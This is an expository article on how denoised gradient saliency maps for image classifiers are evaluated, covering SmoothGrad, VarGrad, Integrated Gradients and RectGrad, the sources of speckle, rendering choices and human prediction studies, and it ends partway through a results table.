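# How denoised gradient saliency maps are evaluated

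## What is a gradient saliency map, and how is it denoised?

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". A saliency map is an array with one number for each pixel, called its attribution value, which represents the pixel's importance to one of those scores. Displayed as a picture with brighter pixels for higher values, the map gives a quick view of what the network may depend on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan. A doctor could use the map to see which part of the scan led to the prediction.

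The simplest saliency maps are computed from derivatives and look speckled. Researchers have proposed many denoising methods, which reduce the speckle during the computation, afterwards, or by changing how the model is trained. These methods are hard to judge because a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate, and nobody has the correct map to compare it with. The exact definitions also matter, because papers sometimes use the same name for different computations.

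### The raw gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier simple enough to read directly. If the score for class $c$ were a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

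$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This is the raw gradient. A large entry means that a tiny change to the corresponding pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes every entry. Simonyan and colleagues use the score from before the softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

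A colour image has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so the raw gradient does too. To get one value per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets the attribution value 0.7, and the map doesn't show which channel it came from or that it was negative.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that dropping the sign of the gradient gives clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest this is because a ball produces negative gradients when it is dark against a bright background and positive ones when it is white against a dark background. The sign is informative on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white. They also cap attribution values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have much higher gradients than the rest and can otherwise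 make the map almost entirely black. These choices change the map before any denoising, so a fair comparison of denoising methods has to keep them fixed.

Even with these adjustments, the raw maps are noisy. In a map for a gazelle, Smilkov and colleagues saw bright pixels scattered seemingly at random, which only roughly matched the regions a person would pick out. This speckle is spatial noise, which here means variation between neighbouring attribution values that follows no structure in the image. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle is an artefact of sharply fluctuating derivatives or accurately reflects how the network decides.

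### SmoothGrad and its variants

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds noise to the image in order to remove it from the map. The procedure is to make a copy of the image, add an independent random number to every pixel value, and compute the raw gradient of the copy. After doing this $n$ times, one averages the $n$ gradients pixel by pixel. Let $x$ be the image, $x+\epsilon_k$ its $k$-th noisy copy and $g_k$ the raw gradient of that copy. The SmoothGrad map $\bar{g}$ is then:

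$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. Smilkov and colleagues express $\sigma$ as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value. They judged by eye that 10% to 20% gave the best balance between sharpening the map and keeping the structure of the image, though the ideal level varied from image to image. More copies gave a smoother map, with little visible change beyond 50. Using $n$ copies takes $n$ backward passes instead of one.

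The smoothed model returns the average score over all such noisy copies, $\tilde{S}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,S_c(x+\epsilon)$. Under mild conditions, the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use this to show that signed SmoothGrad, in the limit of many copies, is the exact gradient of the smoothed model, which differs slightly from the model that classifies the image. Another version, also called SmoothGrad, takes absolute values of the gradients before averaging, and its result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

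Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, deny that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. Their Taylor expansion of SmoothGrad's average contains the raw gradient plus terms made of higher derivatives and even powers of $\sigma$, with no separate term for smoothing. But a Gaussian average of any sufficiently smooth function has this kind of series, so their formula looks more like another way to write the smoothing than a refutation of it.

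Two variants keep the noisy copies and change how one combines them. SmoothGrad-Squared, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it, squares each gradient and then averages:

$$\frac{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_n^2}{n}$$

It had no publication of its own; Hooker and colleagues found it as the default setting in the open-source code for SmoothGrad. VarGrad, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, introduced, takes the variance of the noisy gradients:

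$$\frac{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_n^2}{n} - \bar{g}^2$$

The formulas imply that SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. However, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for a different calculation. It cites Hooker and colleagues for the method but averages the maps before squaring rather than after. A made-up example with two pixels and four noisy copies shows how much the order matters.

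| Way of combining the four gradients | Pixel A: 2, 2, 2, 2 | Pixel B: 3, −1, 3, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (average) | 2 | 1 |
| Average of absolute values | 2 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (square, then average) | 4 | 5 |
| Square of the average | 4 | 1 |
| VarGrad (variance) | 0 | 4 |

Squaring the average keeps the pixels in the same order by absolute value, so a test that uses only their order gives the same result for that version as for SmoothGrad. Averaging the squares can rank pixel B first, because fluctuations in a pixel's gradient also raise its score.

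VarGrad measures only how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. Seo and colleagues show that its series expansion contains only higher derivatives, without the raw gradient. For a purely linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every noisy copy, so VarGrad is zero for every pixel, however much the classifier depends on it. It is not obvious why this variance should indicate a pixel's importance, and Seo and colleagues only conjecture that higher derivatives and sensible explanations are related.

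### Integrated Gradients

Later comparisons constantly use Integrated Gradients, both as an alternative to SmoothGrad and as a method to denoise. It addresses a different weakness of the raw gradient, saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only input that could have raised the output.

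Their remedy is to add up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information (for images, usually a black one), to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $i$ indexes the pixels. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by $x - x' = 2$ gives 1, the full increase in the output. In general, the attribution values sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

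In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points on the line (a Riemann sum) replaces the integral, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a black pixel always gets zero when the baseline is black, even if the object to recognise is a black ball.

Integrated Gradients maps are speckled too. SmoothGrad and VarGrad can also be applied to them, because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines both methods for any saliency map, not just the raw gradient.

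### Other families of denoising methods

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods that add noise to the input as post-processing, because they can be applied to almost any gradient method without changing it. Other families of methods change other parts of the process.

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues add noise to a network's weights by multiplying them by random numbers close to 1. They compute a saliency map for each altered network and average the maps. They recommend increasing the noise until the gap between the network's accuracy and chance has shrunk by about 5%. Their FusionGrad method adds noise to both the weights and the image.

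*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that SmoothGrad's noise pushes some pixels beyond the lowest or highest value an image can have. At a noise level of 20%, this happened to about 12.6% of pixel values in a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. The paper's method, AdaptGrad, limits the sampling range by giving each pixel its own $\sigma$, in proportion to its distance from the nearer limit, so a pixel that is already almost black or white gets hardly any noise.

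RectGrad (Kim, Seo and colleagues, *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, 2019) changes the backward pass. At each layer, it multiplies every unit's activation by the gradient arriving at it and lets the gradient through only where the product exceeds a threshold, such as the layer's 98th percentile. After the backward pass, it multiplies the result by the input image. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) proposes dropping this last step because it biases the map against pixels with values near zero.

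*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Guided IG; Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) changes the path from baseline to image. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients (for example, the lowest 10%) towards their final values, in order to avoid regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. The attributions still satisfy completeness, because their total depends only on the two ends of the path, but the method divides that total differently among the pixels. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) keeps the path and reweights each step to count only the "important direction", which is the direction of the gradient. It works with any version of Integrated Gradients that uses a Riemann sum.

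The remaining methods change the model, so the cleaner map describes a different classifier from the original. One method replaces ReLU, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth curve called softplus. Another trains the network on noisy images, which Smilkov and colleagues found to sharpen its maps. Adversarial training uses images with small alterations designed to fool the network, and *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports more interpretable maps from networks that resist such alterations.

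### Three things called noise

All these methods are designed to reduce spatial noise, the speckle within one map. Computing the raw gradient involves no random draws, so the same model and image give the same speckled map every time.

Sampling error is the difference between two runs of a method that uses random draws. By the formulas above, the variance of SmoothGrad's average at a pixel is the variance of a single noisy gradient, which VarGrad estimates, divided by $n$. Using four times as many copies therefore halves the typical error. Spatial noise can remain even when sampling error is small. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a SmoothGrad map of a dog settled at around 50 to 70 copies but still had visible speckle at 100. They attribute the speckle to out-of-range samples and define a method's "inherent noise" as the probability of drawing one. AdaptGrad lowers that probability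 by construction, so a low value alone does not show that the map has less speckle.

Integrated Gradients uses no random draws, but it has a numerical error that depends on the number of steps in the sum. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) found IDGI more sensitive to the step size than the methods it modifies.

Training the same architecture twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, produces two slightly different networks, and their gradients can differ too. Hooker and colleagues trained every model in their benchmark five times to check that such differences did not drive the accuracies they measured. Averaging over more noisy copies of an image cannot remove this variation, because every copy passes through the same network. NoiseGrad averages over many networks, but they are all small alterations of a single trained one.

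Researchers evaluate denoised maps by inspecting them visually, measuring localisation (the overlap with a region people have marked), and estimating the spatial noise in a single map. They also measure concentration, which is how much of the attribution falls in a few pixels, and stability, which is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly. To test faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, they remove or add pixels in order of attribution value, randomise the model's weights, or build data and models so that they know beforehand which features the model must use.

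## Is the noise an error or a true record of the model?

Several of these measurements give a map a better score for having less speckle. Whether they should depends on where the speckle comes from. If the scattered pixels are central to how the network recognises a gazelle, a method that removes them makes the map easier to read but less accurate, and should get credit only for legibility. If the pixels have little to do with the decision, removing them improves the map.

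The backward pass computes the raw gradient exactly, apart from rounding. None of the accounts below contradicts this, but they differ on whether the gradient at a single point is a good measure of importance.

### Derivatives that fluctuate

Smilkov and colleagues offered their account as a conjecture. They moved gradually from one image to a copy with very faint noise added (standard deviation 0.01). A person can't tell the original from the noisy copy, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for one chosen pixel changed a lot, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. They argued that the derivative at any one of these images is therefore less informative than a local average.

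This evidence is weak because it follows one pixel across many inputs, whereas speckle is variation across many pixels at one input. Fluctuation produces speckle only if neighbouring pixels fluctuate differently, and the plot doesn't show whether they do. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledged that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

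In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) describe a mechanism that could make derivatives this erratic. They built ReLU networks that map one number to another, with 200 units per hidden layer and random starting weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

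"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers the gradient passes through. The gradient is a sum over paths through active units. In each layer, half the units are active for a given input but only a quarter are active for both, so the share of paths in common halves with every layer. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, slow this decay to roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ when combined with batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations), where $\beta$ is a scaling factor for each block. At 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.1 for $\beta=1$.

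Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, list shattering among the causes of noisy maps and describe the irregularity as "baked in by training". But Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks before training and expected training to reduce shattering. Their theorem also compares gradients at different inputs, so it has the same gap as the plot by Smilkov and colleagues. A better test would compare maps from trained networks of equal depth, with and without skip connections. If shattering is the main cause of speckle, those without skip connections should have much noisier maps.

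### Features that the network doesn't filter out

Kim and colleagues objected that many denoising methods assumed causes of the noise that nobody had rigorously verified. They attribute the noise to irrelevant features that get through the ReLU units in the forward pass. A pixel can have a nonzero derivative only if a chain of active units connects it to the output, so when irrelevant features activate these units, the gradient flows back to the pixels behind them.

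To show that a map can highlight useless pixels, they replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. A network trained on these images reached 73.1% accuracy, close to the normal network's 74.6%. Because the raw gradient was still nonzero on the patch, they concluded that saliency maps can misrepresent the model.

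That conclusion seems too strong. The repeat of the experiment, which compared methods, used the same patch in every image. Training does little to reduce a network's response to a patch that never changes. The nonzero derivative correctly shows that slightly altering the patch would change this network's score, even though the patch is irrelevant to the task.

To test the model more directly, they next took 100 correctly classified images, marked the object by hand or by mask, and blanked out activations inside the network, either on the object or on the background. Blanking the object reduced the network's margin for the correct class more than blanking the background did. Yet when they inspected the activations by eye, background features seemed to get through about as often as object features. They left measuring this to later work. They also followed the gradient backwards through a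 larger network, Inception V4, and saw weak background values grow toward the input. RectGrad's threshold at every layer stops this accumulation, which a single threshold on the finished map can't do.

RectGrad did well in their comparisons. It put less attribution on the patch than most other methods and less on the background than all of them. It also had the smallest differences between neighbouring values. They also ran two tests that replace pixels with a constant value and retrain the network. The first replaces the pixels a map ranks highest, so accuracy should fall. The second replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, so accuracy should stay high. The scores below are the area under the accuracy curve for the first test and the area over it for the second, so lower is better in both.

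| Map | Highest-ranked pixels replaced | Lowest-ranked pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Raw gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

In the first test, RectGrad barely beats Gradient × Input, which multiplies the raw gradient by the image. RectGrad includes the same multiplication, so most of its advantage over the raw gradient there may come from that step rather than from filtering. RectGrad's lead is much clearer in the second test, but Kim and colleagues thresholded the competing maps to make them similarly sparse, which may have removed some of the ordering that this test relies on.

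### Gradients that point away from real images

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) considers the direction of the gradient. Most possible arrays of pixel values look like static, and many researchers assume that real images lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay realistic. A gradient may point partly along this space and partly out of it.

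To have a surface they knew exactly, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. They then used it to generate a new data set of images that each had 1,024 pixels but depended on only 10 numbers. They projected each map into the tangent space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the whole map. A random map would score about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx 0.1$, and the raw gradient averaged 0.31. A map with a score of 0.31 has about 90% of its squared length outside the tangent space.

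The part inside the tangent space had structure. For an image of a 3, it was negative where extra strokes would have made an 8. The part outside was scattered spots, much like the speckle in a raw map. In a user study, people compared two maps of the same digit and picked the more structured one. They picked the map with the larger share in the tangent space 315 times and the other map 143 times.

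The tangent share started at the random level, rose early in training, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, so the speckle can't just be left over from the random starting weights. With adversarial training, the share avoided this decline and reached 0.68. High accuracy alone doesn't ensure a high tangent share. Bordt and colleagues construct a classifier that makes no test errors but whose gradient is orthogonal to the tangent space for nearly half of its inputs. This is likely because training images vary mostly along the surface and so barely constrain the derivative in other directions.

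In their view, the part outside fails as an explanation because it has no meaningful relationship to the data, even if it is "highly salient to the model". They don't claim that it misrepresents the model.

### One function with several slopes

The four accounts can all be right, and none of them shows that the raw gradient misdescribes the model's response to a tiny change. A function of one variable makes it easier to see what is at stake:

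$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

The graph is a straight line with a ripple that never moves it by more than 0.1. But differentiating multiplies the ripple's height by its frequency, so the derivative ranges from −4 to 6. Averaging over Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ shrinks the ripple by a factor of $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004, and leaves a slope of almost exactly 1. Real networks may be similarly sensitive to high frequencies.

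At $x=0$, then, the raw derivative is 6 and the smoothed one is 1. Each predicts how much $f$ will change when $x$ increases:

| Increase in $x$ | Actual change in $f$ | Prediction from slope 6 | Prediction from slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 3.000 | 0.500 |

A slope of 6 is right for tiny changes in $x$ and a slope of 1 for large ones, but neither is much good in between. The ripple is a real part of the function. Between $x=0.031$ and $x=0.094$, $f$ falls by about 0.14, although a slope of 1 predicts a rise of 0.06. An explanation of that fall has to include the ripple, but a description of how $x$ generally affects the output is better without it.

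The smoothed slope is the exact derivative of the smoothed model, as *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves for signed SmoothGrad in general. This holds even though a ReLU network has kinks, because the score is continuous and the noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad also equals the slope that C-LIME obtains by fitting a linear function to the model's outputs around the image.

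Averaging more noisy copies therefore brings SmoothGrad closer to the smoothed model's gradient, not to the raw gradient. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) similarly describes a related estimator as unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for the gradient of the original. In the example, the bias at $x=0$ is −5, which is an error only if one wants to explain the original function.

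Sarpong and Commey point out that taking absolute values before averaging breaks the identity. In this example, the average of $|f'|$ is about 3.25 at every $x$. No smoothed version of $f$ has that slope everywhere, because averaging $f$ over a fixed noise distribution leaves its long-run rise at 1 per unit. The extra 2.25 comes from the ripple, which no longer cancels. A map labelled SmoothGrad may therefore remove fluctuation or add it to the score, depending on whether absolute values are taken before averaging.

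### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo and colleagues denied this because their series has no separate smoothing term. The one-dimensional example shows where the smoothing went. At $x=0$ and $\sigma=0.1$, their series is

$$1 + 5\left(1 - 12.5 + 78.1 - 325.5 + \dots\right)$$

The bracket is the standard series for $e^{-12.5}$, so the total is the smoothed slope of 1. The higher derivatives cancel the ripple, and the two descriptions agree.

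They stop agreeing if the series is cut short. Stopping after the first correction gives −56.5 instead of 1, although with $\sigma=0.01$ it gives 5.38, close to the exact value of 5.41. Reading SmoothGrad as "the raw gradient plus a correction" is therefore safe only when the noise is small compared with the scale on which the derivative fluctuates, and SmoothGrad is meant for noise that is large compared with that scale.

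ReLU networks are a bigger problem for the series. Before the softmax, their score is piecewise linear, so every higher derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the series reduces to the raw gradient. For example, $|x|$ is the sum of two ReLU units. At $x=0.05$ its slope is 1 and the series also gives 1, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ gives 0.38, because many noisy copies land on the other side of the kink. Seo and colleagues assume a smooth score and defend this by noting that networks can approximate smooth functions. However, two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. $f(x)$ and $x$ never differ by more than 0.1, but their derivatives differ by up to 5. Seo and colleagues ran no experimental test, because computing the series for a real network is intractable. The smoothed-model description needs neither assumption, so it is the better one to use.

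### Three targets for evaluation

A denoised map could be accurate about the model at this input, about the smoothed model, or about the evidence in the image.

To test whether a map describes the model at a given input, the evaluator changes that image and checks how the original network responds. If the changes are tiny, the raw gradient is the correct answer and denoising can only move the map away from it. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measure this distance as "fidelity error" and prove an upper bound that grows in proportion to $\sigma$. They recommend high fidelity for debugging a misclassification. Insertion and deletion tests also use the original network, but they use only the order of the pixels and make large changes, for which a smoothed map may well be the better guide. On tests of this kind, Myana and colleagues' method, a variant of Integrated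 Gradients that limits the influence of irregular gradients, led the next-best method by only 0.44% on average, while its stability improved about 47-fold. Randomising the weights is a useful minimum check, since a map that ignores the weights can't describe the model.

If the target is the smoothed model, the reference is the average gradient over a very large number of noisy copies of the image, and the evaluator can measure how far a 50-copy map is from it. The noise level defines the smoothed model, so it has to be reported with the map. It is also worth checking that the smoothed model assigns the image to the same class as the original network, because otherwise its gradient explains a decision the original network didn't make. Smoothing guarantees stability, so a map's stability is weak evidence of its quality for this target. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a model whose output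 never exceeds $F$ in size, the SmoothGrad map at noise level $\sigma$ changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ times the change in the input. Enough noise therefore makes the map of any such model stable, whether or not the map remains informative.

Localisation tests and tests that retrain a network after removing pixels suit the third target, the evidence in the image. Retraining shows which pixels contain information that a new network can learn from, but the original network may have used others. Ye and Farnia's case for smoothing also applies to this target, because someone who wants to discover which parts of a medical scan indicate a disease needs a map that doesn't depend on the particular training run. None of this establishes that a map is faithful to the model. Bordt and colleagues note that a random map drawn from the tangent space looks structured but has no connection to the model.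 And if a network recognises fireboats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly on localisation.

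## What can people judge by looking at the maps?

The simplest way to argue for a denoising method is to show its maps next to the raw ones. Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad only this way. They gave no scores because there is no correct map to score against, and they called the quantitative evaluation of maps an unsolved problem.

### The visual case for SmoothGrad

The maps came from Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and from a small network trained on MNIST digits. The researchers looked for two qualities. A map is visually coherent if it highlights the object and leaves the background dark. It is discriminative if it highlights the object of the class it explains and not other objects. For a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should highlight only the monkey.

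"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" used a random sample of 200 images to judge coherence. It compared SmoothGrad with the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass. SmoothGrad's maps were "consistently" more coherent than those from the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was prone to fail, especially on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. The printed comparison shows three images where SmoothGrad made a big difference and three where it made little. Maps for more than 200 images are online.

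This is more transparent than showing a handful of favourable examples, but the researchers judged the maps themselves and did not report a count of wins and losses. Their idea of coherence, like a localisation score, assumes that the network uses the object.

The two-object test is harder to pass by accident because both maps come from the same image and only the class score changes. A method that merely traced outlines would produce the same map twice. Smilkov and colleagues scaled each map to the range 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other, and coloured the result from blue through grey to red. In their examples, SmoothGrad separated the two objects best and Guided Backpropagation worst.

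It is less clear what the subtraction means. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". With signed, unscaled gradients, subtraction answers the second question exactly, because the difference between two gradients is the gradient of the difference between the scores. This is no longer true with absolute values, which Smilkov and colleagues preferred for photographs. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 0.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog". Brightening the pixel raises the cat score and lowers the dog score, so it matters a lot for which class wins. But both absolute values are 0.5, so their difference is zero and the pixel appears grey. Scaling the maps separately causes another problem. If the cat map has one extreme value, scaling pushes its other pixels towards zero, and the dog's colour fills the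 picture.

Researchers can also give viewers the two-object test as a quiz, which yields a success rate instead of the researcher's own impression. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people from 21 countries heatmaps for photographs with at least two objects and asked which of two objects the model was focusing on. The viewers didn't know which text prompt had produced the map. A correct answer shows that the map points to the requested object, but not that the model used those pixels.

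Smilkov and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's settings by eye too. One grid showed maps for five photographs of gazelles at different noise levels, with each map made from 50 noisy copies. A similar grid for digits used 100 copies, and another varied the number of copies at 10% noise. A viewer can see reasonably well when extra copies stop changing a map. But a viewer can judge only which noise level gives the most readable maps, not which level is correct, because each level shows the gradient of a different smoothed model.

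### Rendering choices that add or remove speckle

Turning a saliency map into a picture involves several decisions, each of which can change how noisy the map looks even if the denoising method stays the same.

The first choice is whether to show signed or absolute values. Four neighbouring pixels with the values 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 appear as stripes in a red-and-blue picture of signed values, but as an even patch in a picture of absolute values.

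The derivatives for the three colour channels then have to be combined into one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Another option is to add the three signed derivatives, which gives the effect of raising all three channels equally. A pixel with derivatives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a maximum of 0.5 and a sum of 1.5, while one with 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1 has a maximum of 0.9 and a sum of 0. The second pixel is therefore brighter than the first if the map uses the maximum, but darker if it uses the sum. When the channels fluctuate separately, adding cancels some of the fluctuation, while the maximum keeps the largest part of it, so summed maps can look smoother.

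Extreme values have the largest effect. In a made-up map of 100 pixels, the object covers 20 pixels with the value 4. In the background, 40 pixels have the value 0 and 39 have the value 2, scattered as speckle. The last pixel is an outlier with the value 100. A screen shows brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the program divides each value by the largest and multiplies by 255.

| Rendering | Background at 0 | Speckle at 2 | Object at 4 | Outlier at 100 |
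|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0 | 5 | 10 | 255 |
| Clip at the 99th percentile (4) | 0 | 128 | 255 | 255 |
| Clip at the 75th percentile (2) | 0 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Clip at the 99th percentile, then square | 0 | 64 | 255 | 255 |

Without clipping, the map is a white dot on black, and neither the object nor the speckle is visible. Clipping at the 99th percentile, as Smilkov and colleagues recommend, reveals both. Clipping at the 75th percentile makes the speckle as bright as the object. Squaring the clipped values makes the speckle fainter without changing how the pixels rank by brightness, and a colour scale that stays dark through its lower half would do much the same.

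An outlier can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose two methods return the same array, except that the first method's array contains one extreme value. If neither map is clipped, the second map looks far noisier, although the speckle is identical. The first method can therefore seem to remove noise just by producing that value.

Multiplying the map by the image also makes it look cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues found the products simpler and sharper, but warned that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. For example, suppose the gradient has sizes 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 across a row of six pixels, and the image has values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The product is 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 3, which has no speckle in the dark half and has an edge that wasn't in the gradient. If an equivalent network takes black as 1 and white as 0, its gradients have the same sizes, but the product is 1, 3, 1,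 0, 0, 0, and the speckle disappears from the other half.

One argument for multiplying the gradient by the input is that, in a linear model, weight times input is exactly what a pixel contributes to the score. Smilkov and colleagues therefore printed their comparison both with and without the multiplication, so readers can see how much of the improvement comes from it.

Even the printed size matters. Shrinking a map to a thumbnail usually averages neighbouring pixels, which is a form of denoising in itself.

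### Why inspection favours some maps

An author who chooses the examples can make almost any method look good. Suppose a method gives the nicer map for only 30% of images. Out of 200 images, that is still about 60, more than enough to fill a figure. If the author instead drew six images at random, the chance that the method would give the nicer map for all six is $0.3^6$, or about 1 in 1,400.

Viewers also know what is in the photograph and expect to see it in the map. In the user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, participants looked at a model's maps and explained why they would recommend or reject the model. For a normally trained model, 30% of those shown raw gradients and 40% of those shown SmoothGrad said that the maps highlighted the part of the image they expected. This match gives viewers a reason to like a map, but it is evidence about the model only if their expectation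 was right.

Sharp edges are attractive for a similar reason. They make the object easy to recognise, which a viewer may mistake for a sign that the network recognised it the same way. An edge detector draws a crisp outline of a gazelle without using the network at all. Guided Backpropagation gives the sharpest maps but separates two objects least well, which shows that a map can be sharp without depending much on the class.

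### What a fair figure needs

Most of these problems are easy to fix. The author should choose the images at random and report how many there were. The sample should include images the network misclassifies, since people often turn to a map to understand a mistake. The figure should also show failures about as often as they occur. The author can put images that deserve special attention in a separate panel and explain why they were chosen.

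A figure that compares methods should treat signs and channels the same way for each one, and use the same percentile, colour scale and printed size. The cut-off value at that percentile can differ between methods, because they produce numbers of very different sizes. If one method multiplies by the image as part of its definition, as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does, the figure should also show the other methods multiplied by the image.

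The author should also fix the noise level and the number of copies before drawing the images. Picking the best-looking noise level for each photograph would give SmoothGrad several attempts and the raw gradient only one. It also helps if the people comparing the maps don't know which method made each one. These steps let readers trust that the difference they see is typical and comes from the method, though they don't make the pictures a test of faithfulness.

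### Can people predict the model better?

A stricter approach is to give people a task that depends on understanding the model and measure how well they do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative experiment of this kind for denoising, because the experiment included both the raw gradient and SmoothGrad (80 copies, with $\sigma=0.2$).

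The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the responses of the 723 who passed their attention checks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's prediction and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then predicted the model's answer on seven new images without maps. Showing maps at this stage could have given away the answers without teaching participants anything about the model.

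In the first of three scenarios, a network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart. In the third, an ImageNet network often confused red foxes and kit foxes. In the husky and fox scenarios, the network was wrong on half the images shown, so someone who simply named the right animal would score 50%.

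Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no maps. Another saw a control map that marked visually striking parts of the image without using the network. This control tested whether seeing any map makes people pay more attention. Two of the methods compared, Grad-CAM and Occlusion, do not use pixel gradients. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, and Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the network's score. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three sessions, computed from the published session scores.

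| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Raw gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
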